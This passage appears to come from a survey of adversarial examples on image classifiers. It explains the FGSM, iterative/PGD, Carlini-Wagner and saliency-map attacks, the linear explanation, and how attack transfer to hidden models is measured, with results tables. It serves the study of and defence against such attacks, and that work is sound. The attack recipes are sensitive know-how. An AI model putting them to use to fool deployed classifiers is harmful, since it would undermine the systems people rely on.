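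"Imperceptible" is thus too strong even for very small budgets, if it means that the change has no effect on a person. It is also unnecessary. Elsayed and colleagues argue that the definition of an adversarial example should require neither invisibility nor disagreement with human judgement, because either requirement would rule out adversarial examples for humans. They count the model's answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the clean image, and assume that the perturbation is too small to change the true class. That assumption is mostly safe for photographs at the usual budgets, but not for MNIST at a budget of 0.4.

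### Attackers who have no need to hide

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made a more practical objection. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past the copyright filter, but the audience will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. A thief unlocking a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera. They grant that an inconspicuous attack may go undetected for longer, but consider this convenient rather than essential.

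They also showed that a norm-based defence may offer little protection against such attackers. The best MNIST defence of the time withstood L∞ perturbations up to 0.3, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background, well away from the strokes of the digit. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts. The simplest attack is to submit ordinary, unperturbed images until the model gets one wrong, and defences that raise the ordinary error rate make this easier.

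Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this in the paper itself. In his view, the share of ordinary images a model gets wrong matters less for security than whether its errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by other models. Gradient attacks produce errors with all three properties.

He also co-wrote the fullest reply, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). The paper concedes that small-norm attacks are a poor match for real threats. But it argues that an attacker who can change an image in any way can also make a small change, so a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against the freer attacker. It also gives a reason for studying these attacks that doesn't depend on a real attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure,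 but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

The first argument assumes that the attacker can set pixel values directly, so it is weaker for attacks such as putting stickers on a road sign. Robustness to small-norm attacks also doesn't ensure robustness to other kinds. Goodfellow and colleagues had meant norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to others, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, the solutions found by 2018 did not. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, describes small-norm robustness as necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary only while the perturbation budget is too small to change what the picture shows. On MNIST, a budget of 0.4 can turn some 3s into 5s, so a model that never changes its answer will mislabel them.

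## The linear explanation and gradient-based attacks

Szegedy and colleagues only guessed at why adversarial examples exist. Other early explanations attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that networks behave too much like linear functions and that their inputs have so many dimensions that tiny changes add up to a large change in the output.

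### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model scores an image by multiplying each of its n values by a weight and adding the products, written w · x. A perturbation η changes the score by w · η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. Under an L∞ budget, each ηᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the attacker does to the other pixels. The attacker can therefore maximise every term separately, adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative:

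η = ε · sign(w)

Each term then equals ε|wᵢ|. If m is the average absolute weight, the score shifts by

ε · m · n

The L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels the image has, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, each value contributes 0.00007 to the shift, but together they contribute 10.5. Raising one logit by that much relative to the others multiplies the odds of its class by about 36,000. If the attacker chose the signs at random instead, most contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be ε · m · √n, or about 0.03. This is why random noise does much less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same size.

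Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. The model responds to the faint signal that matches its weights, even though the photograph contains much stronger ones.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but it does have a gradient at each input. Near an image x, the loss is approximately

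J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(x, y)

where ∇ₓJ is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is a linear score with the slopes in place of the weights, so the best perturbation follows in the same way:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS search needs many.

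The two-pixel classifier from the opening section shows how accurate the approximation is. The attack there shifted each pixel by 0.05, which is an FGSM step with ε = 0.05. With slopes of −1.80 and +1.35, the formula predicts a loss increase of 0.05 × (1.80 + 1.35) = 0.158. The actual increase is 0.173, because softmax and the logarithm make the loss slightly nonlinear. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the loss always rises as the score for the true class falls, so FGSM gives exactly the worst perturbation within the budget.

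| Model | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after rescaling, so ε is about a fifth of the typical variation in a pixel.

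Goodfellow and colleagues used the same attack to test rival explanations. Averaging several networks should remove adversarial examples if they come from the quirks of individual networks, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of MNIST images when the attack used the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it used a single member. They also tested whether a model trained to learn what digits look like, and not just to tell them apart, would be harder to fool. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of perturbed ones. Adding random noise of ±ε to the training images helped little, leaving the error under FGSM at 86.2%.

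### Following the line beyond the budget

If the linear account is right, a network should behave predictably along the whole direction that FGSM picks. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 both ways along this direction and plotted the ten logits against ε. The curves consisted of long straight pieces. The network was right only near the original image, and wrong answers persisted over wide ranges of ε. The adversarial examples therefore formed continuous regions rather than the fine pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined.

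Maxout networks are piecewise linear by construction, so this plot matters because it shows that the linear pieces were long. It covered only one digit on one network. Carlini and Wagner later tested more broadly, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They moved in a straight line from each image to an adversarial version and recorded the logit of the attacker's chosen class. The correlation between that logit and the distance travelled was above 0.9.

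Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a model that does not behave linearly, the radial basis function network that had made no errors on pure noise. It misclassified 55.4% of MNIST images perturbed by FGSM with an ε of 0.25, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. Its confidence can fall below 10% because the ten class probabilities are separate and need not add up to 1. They consider low confidence the right response to an input the model cannot classify reliably.

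Such units generalise poorly, though, because they respond only near particular points. When the researchers built deeper networks with enough of this nonlinearity to resist perturbations, the networks could not fit their training data well. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the nearly linear components designers choose to make gradient descent work also make networks vulnerable.

### Taking many small steps

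FGSM uses one gradient for the whole step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found that on large photographs this gradient is a reliable guide only over a short distance. On the ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 with an ε of only 2 brightness levels. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to 32 levels and fell close to zero only at 128, where the perturbation ruins the image for people too. If the model were linear, a longer step in the same direction would keep doing more damage.

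Their basic iterative method takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip each value so that it is within ε of the original and between 0 and 255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" sets the step size α to one brightness level and the number of rounds to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 rounds for an ε of 8 and 20 for an ε of 16. It also introduces a variant that lowers the loss for the class the network considers least likely, because ImageNet has many similar classes and mistaking one breed of sled dog for another is not a very interesting error.

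*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, by the same three researchers, reports accuracies that show how much the repetition and the choice of target matter. The network tested was an ordinary Inception v3, which classified about 78% of clean images correctly.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
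| Basic iterative method, away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

With a single step, the network was more accurate at a budget of 16 levels than at 8. With many steps towards the same class, it got almost everything wrong. Repeating the step helped much less when the attack moved away from the true class. Kurakin and colleagues report an error of 63% to 69% for FGSM over budgets from 2 to 32, so the basic iterative method was only modestly stronger.

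Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is now the usual name for this family of attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)))

where Π moves a point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ budget this is the same clipping as in the basic iterative method. Biggio and colleagues had used a similar projection against PDF filters in 2013. Mądry and colleagues also start each run from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, and can repeat the attack from several starting points and keep the worst result.

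To see whether PGD gets stuck in poor solutions, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses were nearly equal. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that the runs could have missed a rare point with much higher loss.

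The extra steps matter most against networks trained to resist adversarial examples. On one such CIFAR-10 network, with an ε of 8 levels, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD spends a fixed budget, whereas Carlini and Wagner, like Szegedy and colleagues, look for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class t. For the L₂ norm, they solve

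minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where δ is the perturbation and Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The function f is the gap between the strongest other class and the target. With κ set to 0, the penalty disappears as soon as the target draws level, and the attack can concentrate on shrinking the perturbation. A larger κ demands that the target lead by that margin, which produces more confident errors.

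The attack uses 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest c that works, running 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser in each round. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write each value of the new image as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and let the optimiser change v freely. The result stays in range because tanh always lies between −1 and 1.

They compared seven versions of f and found that the worst produced distances three times as large as the best. Versions based on probabilities can do badly because softmax is nearly flat when a network is confident. At the original image, the target's probability barely responds to any change, so the attack needs an enormous c to make progress. Closer to the boundary, the probability rises steeply, and the same c makes the optimiser move towards the target class while ignoring distance. For a version that asked only for a target probability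 above one half, the best c averaged a million. Logits change at a much steadier rate, so one value of c works for the whole search.

On Inception v3 with random target classes, the L∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.006. The iterative sign method succeeded on 99% of images with an average largest change of 0.01, and FGSM succeeded on 2%. Carlini and Wagner could give an ImageNet photograph any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. The L₂ version of their attack is 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L₂ attacks, but takes at most a few minutes per image.

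Using logits also defeated defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. The defender divides the logits by a constant, typically 100, during training and removes the division afterwards. This makes the logits much larger, and their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482 in Carlini and Wagner's test. Softmax then gives probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves earlier attacks with no gradient to follow. The defence's designers had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks still found adversarial examples every time, with perturbations on MNIST only slightly larger than without the defence (an average L₂ distance of 2.2 instead of 1.76).

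### Changing only a few pixels

Papernot and colleagues wanted to change as few pixels as possible, which corresponds to an L₀ budget. Sign-based attacks don't work for this because they change nearly every pixel, so they instead calculated the Jacobian, a table of the slope of every output with respect to every input. It shows how brightening each pixel would affect the target class and all the others.

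The attack uses the Jacobian to build a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its usefulness to the attack. A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the target class's output or raise the sum of the other outputs. Otherwise, its score is the slope of the target output times the absolute value of the summed slopes of the others. Few single pixels avoid a zero score, so the algorithm scores pairs. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target output and 0.1 for the sum of the others, and a second has slopes of −0.5 and −6. Each would score zero alone, but the pair's slopes add up to 4.5 and −5.9, which gives a score of about 27.

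The attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, removes them from the search, recalculates the Jacobian and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target class or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. Like Carlini and Wagner, Papernot and colleagues got better results from the scores before softmax than from the final probabilities.

They ran the attack on 30,000 MNIST digits, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn and changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. It succeeded in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts and changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time. The changes are visible as white specks, but in a separate test people still correctly named about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels altered, compared with 95.3% of unaltered ones.

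Scoring pairs takes too much computation on large images. An ImageNet input for Inception v3 has 268,203 values, and Carlini and Wagner estimated about 2³⁶ operations per step, so they counted the saliency method as failing on ImageNet. Their own L₀ attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It repeatedly runs the L₂ attack and freezes the pixel that contributed least, until the L₂ attack fails. On MNIST it needed to change 16 pixels on average for a random target, compared with 56 for the saliency method based on logits and 45 for a variant based on probabilities.

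### Linear models that resist

The success of gradient attacks does not prove that linearity causes adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin pointed out a gap in the argument from dimension. The perturbation shifts the score in proportion to n, but the original score w · x can also grow in proportion to n, which would leave the relative effect unchanged.

One test of whether extra pixels make a linear model easier to fool used support vector machines that told handwritten 3s from 7s. One model used the usual 28 by 28 images and the other used copies enlarged to 200 by 200, which have 51 times as many pixels. Making the models misclassify 99% of the digits took L₂ perturbations of 4.6 and 31 respectively, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The extra pixels had not made the model easier to fool.

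However, enlarging an image mostly repeats information, so the weights match the digits as well as before. If the weights had nothing to do with the image, the terms of w · x would largely cancel and the score would grow only with √n, while the worst perturbation would still shift it in proportion to n. The argument from dimension is therefore sound for weights that match the images poorly, but it weakens as the match improves.

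In another of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the left half of each 100 by 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear model learns weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. An ε of 0.007 can shift its score by 0.007 × 5,000 = 35, more than three times the shift in the earlier example with 150,528 inputs. But the scores of the two classes are 5,000 apart, so the attacker must shift the score by 2,500 to reach the boundary. That takes an ε of 0.5, which turns the right half grey, so a person could not classify the image either.

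The formula for the worst perturbation gives a precise condition for when a linear model resists. With labels y of +1 and −1 and a constant b, an image keeps its correct label under every perturbation in the L∞ budget when

y(w · x + b) > ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same expression to train a linear model directly against its worst case, but they argued that linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbations. They reasoned that such a model cannot be constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs. However, a robust classifier's scores can vary around an image as long as they stay on the right side of the boundary.

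How easily a linear model can be fooled depends on the weights it learned. Tanay and Griffin trained models on the 3-against-7 task with different strengths of regularisation, the penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They compared the direction of each model's weights with the direction of the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. With strong regularisation, the two directions were about 4 degrees apart, and fooling the model took visible, digit-like changes. With weak regularisation, they were about 83 degrees apart, and faint noise was enough. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate strength of regularisation.

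*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) explains how two models can be equally accurate but differ so much in how easily they are fooled. If natural images hardly vary in some direction, a designer can add a large weight along it without changing the model's answers on those images. An attacker can then change an image's score at will by moving the image in that direction. The paper demonstrates this with a linear classifier of 3s and 7s, which became steadily easier to fool while its accuracy on ordinary digits stayed the same.

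Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but did not test this. Regularisation was not a simple fix even for their linear models. When they rescaled each pixel before training, accuracy rose, but the weights ended up about 86 degrees from the difference between the class averages.

For deep networks, the evidence supports linearity only close to the input. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is often close to linear for small perturbation budgets, but that successful perturbations have less in common with the gradient as the budget grows, and some point partly against it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The linear account explains well why a gradient step works, but much less well why training produces weights that make it work.

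### A theorem for random convolutional networks

Theorists have studied untrained networks, whose weights are random. In a purely linear model with random weights, the decision boundary is typically about ‖x‖/√d from an input x with d values, where ‖x‖ is the input's L₂ length. Theorems since 2020 give nearly the same distance for random fully connected networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples also exist for random convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, but the distance it proved is larger and it gives no method for finding the perturbation.

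Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, closed both gaps. They considered a network with random weights and a fixed input x with d values, all between −1 and 1. With probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step whose L₂ length is below a constant changes the sign of the output, and with it the predicted class. If most input values are not close to zero, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. For an image with 150,528 values, √d is 388, so the step would be about 0.26% of the image's L₂ length, times an unspecified constant that depends on the network.

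The proof makes the linear argument exact. It shows that, with high probability:

- the output is at most some constant a in size;
- the gradient at the input has a length of at least some constant C;
- the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C.

The slope therefore remains at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign flips. A slightly more technical version of the argument shows the same for a single gradient step.

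The result covers only two-class networks with independent Gaussian weights and a fixed number of layers. The image must be large enough, and the number of channels must not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer, must be smooth. This excludes the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a sharp corner at zero, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for it. The 2025 theorem does cover ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers.

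The theorem does not extend to trained networks, because training changes the weights and makes them depend on one another and on the data. It also does not show that perturbations turn correct classifications into wrong ones, because a random network has not learned to classify. Daniely and Mehalel prove that this architecture is highly sensitive before training, so overfitting cannot be the only source of the sensitivity.

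## What transferability means and how it is measured

The attacks described so far use the gradients of the model they aim to fool. An attacker without the victim's weights has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the victim. Researchers measure transfer in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which attack looks best.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, give a formal definition. For a source model f, a victim f′ and a set of inputs X, it is

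Ω(f, f′) = the number of inputs x in X for which f′(x + δₓ) ≠ f′(x)

where δₓ is the perturbation computed on f for the input x. This counts every change of answer, even a change from a wrong label to the right one. Their experiments, like most later work, count wrong answers instead.

### Error rate and transfer rate

Kurakin and colleagues reported two measures in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. The error rate is the share of all perturbed images that the victim misclassifies, which fits an attacker who submits every image. The transfer rate includes only the images that the surrogate classified correctly before the perturbation and wrongly after it, and is the share of these that the victim also misclassifies. This fits an attacker who first tests each image on the surrogate and discards the failures.

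The source and the victim in the table are two Inception v3 networks trained from different random starting weights. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an ε of 16 brightness levels.

| Attack | Error rate on the source | Error rate on the victim | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Basic iterative method | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% |

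Inception v3 misclassifies nearly 22% of clean images, which explains most of the gap in the last row. The source classified about 780 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, and the attack fooled it on nearly all of them. A 13% transfer rate therefore accounts for about 100 of the victim's errors. Most of the other 220 or so must be on photographs that the source misclassified even without a perturbation. The 32% error rate overstates the attack's success, because it is only about ten points higher than the error rate with no attack.

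The first two rows show a different problem. FGSM's transfer rate is ten points higher than the basic iterative method's, but its error rate is only one point higher. FGSM newly fooled the source on roughly 430 photographs, and about 240 of those also fooled the victim. For the iterative method, the numbers are roughly 560 and 260. The iterative method's transfer rate is lower because it fooled the source more often, which made the rate's denominator larger.

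The transfer rate is also flawed, because it counts photographs that the victim would have got wrong anyway. Several later studies avoid this by starting from images that every model in the test classifies correctly. The rate depends on whether an error means that the victim's first guess is wrong or that the true class is missing from its top five. Switching from the first definition to the second lowers FGSM's transfer rate only from 56% to 50%, but lowers the basic iterative method's from 46% to 15%.

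Raising the perturbation limit ε increases transfer much more than it increases the attack's success on the source model. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source model grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the victim model grew by more than 20%.

### Early tests on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half and trained three small networks. They trained the first two, which had layers of different sizes, on one half, and the third, which had the same design as the first, on the other. They then computed the smallest perturbations that made the first network misclassify every test digit.

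The second network misclassified 26.2% of these digits and the third 5.9%. Each network got about 2% of clean digits wrong, and random noise of the same size raised that error rate to 2.6% at most. A minimal perturbation barely crosses the first network's boundary, so these rates understate what an attacker can do. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations from a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. With Gaussian noise at 0.1, they were still below 3%.

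Differences in perturbation size also make the comparison of six model types harder to interpret. Perturbations computed on the linear classifier with very strong weight decay fooled the other five models on 34% to 76% of digits, but their average size was 0.14. Those computed on the smaller of two ordinary networks fooled the others on 2% to 29% of digits, with an average size of 0.058.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the tests to models that work in very different ways. They compared a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training images. In the first experiment, they trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits and tested whether adversarial examples transferred between models of the same kind. Logistic regression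 was the most vulnerable, with transfer rates above 94%. For neural networks the rate was at least 49%.

In the second experiment, they trained one model of each kind on the same 50,000 digits and tested transfer between kinds. The neural network resisted best, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the perturbed digits, depending on which model the perturbations came from. The decision tree did worst, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29%. A sixth classifier took a majority vote of the other five and still misclassified up to 44.14%. The FGSM attacks used an ε of 0.25. Perturbations computed on the decision tree were smaller, averaging 1.05% by the L₁ measure, against 11.5% for those computed on the neural network, logistic regression and the support vector machine. A low rate of transfer from the tree may therefore only reflect a weaker attack.

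### Why one-step attacks seemed best

Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet that FGSM fooled its own model least often of the three attacks but transferred best, while the attack that almost always fooled its own model transferred worst. They therefore recommended single-step attacks against hidden models, and suggested that the poor transfer of iterative attacks gives a system some indirect protection. They guessed that iterative attacks overfit, because many small steps exploit details of one network's weights that other networks do not share.

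Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, extended the comparison with overfitting. They treat computing an adversarial example as a kind of training, with the surrogates as training data and the hidden victims as test data. In these terms, FGSM underfits because it follows one gradient too far, and the basic iterative method overfits. When they increased the number of steps from one to ten, the iterative method fooled the surrogate more often and other networks less often, as the analogy predicts. By the same analogy, techniques that help a trained model generalise should also help a perturbation transfer, and three of them did.

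### Momentum

The first was momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by its L₁ norm keeps one large gradient from dominating the others. The constant μ sets how much weight earlier gradients get. Transfer was best with μ near 1. At μ = 1, g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

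Suppose the scaled slopes for one pixel over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 2. The basic iterative method moves the pixel up, up, down and up, so it ends two steps above its starting value. With μ = 1, the running total is 3, 5, 4 and 6, so the pixel moves up every time and ends four steps above. The negative slope, which might be a quirk of this network, doesn't change the pixel's direction. The example also illustrates a rival explanation from Dong and colleagues, that steadier steps produce a larger perturbation within the same budget and the extra size may itself help transfer.

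With Inception v3 as the surrogate and an ε of 16, FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images, the basic iterative method on 22.8% and the momentum attack on 48.8%. The momentum attack still fooled the surrogate on every image.

### Random transformations of the input

Image classifiers overfit less when their training pictures include resized and cropped copies. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to the attack. Before computing the gradient at each step, the method has a 0.5 probability of resizing the image from 299 pixels across to a random size below 330 and padding it with zeros to 330. Xie and four of the co-authors had earlier used random resizing and padding as a defence, because such changes can make a perturbation harmless. Including these changes in the attack steers it towards perturbations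 that survive them.

The table shows the share of images misclassified when the attack used Inception v3 as the surrogate and an ε of 15. The last column is for an Inception v3 network trained on adversarial examples, including some from other models.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
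| Basic iterative method | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| Momentum and input diversity | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

The momentum attack fooled Inception v4 on 36.6% of images here and on 48.8% in Dong and colleagues' test, although both used the same surrogate. The two teams used different images, slightly different perturbation budgets and different step sizes, so success rates from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking attacks.

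Another transformation shifts the image. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) introduced an attack that optimises one perturbation over many shifted copies, and saves time by blurring the gradient instead of processing every copy. Combined with input diversity and run on four ordinarily trained surrogates, the attack fooled eight defences on 82% of images on average, though it was not tailored to any of those defences.

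### Several surrogates at once

The third technique is to attack several models at once, which is the equivalent of using more training data. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) averaged the class probabilities of several networks and attacked the average, reasoning that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They used five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When they attacked a single network, the others still classified between 5% and 39% of the perturbed images correctly. When they attacked four together, the fifth classified at most 6% correctly, even though the perturbations were smaller. The root-mean-square change was about 17 brightness levels instead of 23.

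Dong and colleagues found that averaging the surrogates' logits works better than averaging their probabilities or losses. Their attack with three surrogates and momentum made the held-out Inception v3 misclassify 87.9% of images with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. Xie and colleagues used six surrogates with momentum and input diversity to attack adversarially trained networks, which had withstood single surrogates fairly well. Their success rates were 39% to 45%.

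### The 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results of a contest that Google Brain ran at the 2017 NIPS conference. Entrants submitted their attacks and defences as programs. Each attack received 5,000 secret images in batches of 100, and each batch had a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixel levels and a time limit of 500 seconds. The attacks could not query the defences. An attack earned a point each time a defence mislabelled one of its images, so its score was the error rate averaged over all the defences.

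Dong and colleagues' team won the untargeted track, which had 91 entries, with momentum and an ensemble of eight surrogates. Its average score was 0.78, compared with 0.35 for the organisers' best baseline, FGSM. But against the defence that resisted it best, the winning attack succeeded on only 13.6% of images, while the runner-up's lowest success rate was 34.1%.

Xie and colleagues later reproduced the contest's top three defences and three of its baseline models. They report an average success rate of 73.0% for momentum with input diversity, against 66.4% for the winning method. But the three baselines were among the eight surrogates, so half of this test was a white-box attack. On the three defences alone, the averages are 51.4% and 35.7%, so the new attack was less successful than its overall average suggests, but its lead over the winning method was larger.

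### Current attacks on an equal footing

By 2026 there were more than a hundred transfer attacks, most of them tested only under conditions their designers chose. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed them and compared attacks of each type in a common set-up. The set-up uses 1,000 images, an ε of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. The surrogate is normally ResNet-50, and the victims are seven ordinary networks and five defences. They define the success rate as the error rate on all perturbed images. Their averages include the surrogate, which almost every iterative attack fools, so the last column below excludes it.

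| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT, a vision transformer | Adversarially trained network | Average of the 12 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 28.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 21.7% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 33.1% |
| Momentum and input diversity | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% | 45.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% | 75.7% |
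| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 90.4% |

Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM transfers better than the basic iterative method, and this still holds on all 12 victim models. Adding momentum to the iterative method reverses the result on 11 of them. MEF, the best of the attacks that change only how the gradient is computed, looks for a perturbation whose whole neighbourhood also fools the surrogate. OPS, the best of the attacks that transform the input, collects gradients from randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the input.

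The adversarially trained network misclassified about 40% of images under each of the first four attacks, however strong the attack was elsewhere. It probably gets most of these images wrong even without any perturbation, and an error rate does not distinguish those mistakes from successful attacks.

Wang and colleagues also found that many papers had compared their attacks with weak baselines. Two newer attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9% with the surrogate included, while VMI-FGSM, an older momentum attack that also samples gradients at nearby points, averaged 52.7%. Some papers on input-transformation attacks had compared them with gradient-based attacks, which usually transfer less well. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) improves eight momentum attacks by adapting the step size for each pixel. Its claim to the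 best transfer of any optimisation-based attack rests partly on another team's earlier tests.

Other choices can also bias a comparison. Some researchers test perturbed images as decimal numbers in memory, but a real attacker usually has to save the image to a file, which rounds every pixel. Many recent attacks compute gradients on many copies of the image at every step, so part of their advantage comes from extra computation. The ranking of attacks can also depend on the victims. Input diversity averaged 49.6% and the shifting method 38.8%, but against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image first, shifting was ahead by 32.3% to 19.9%.

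### Making the victim give a chosen label

Targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer and is usually measured by the matching rate, the share of perturbed images to which the victim model gives the attacker's chosen label. Ordinary errors have little effect on this rate, because a model that misclassifies an image on its own will rarely pick that label out of 1,000. Liu and colleagues measured a matching rate of 0% for random noise.

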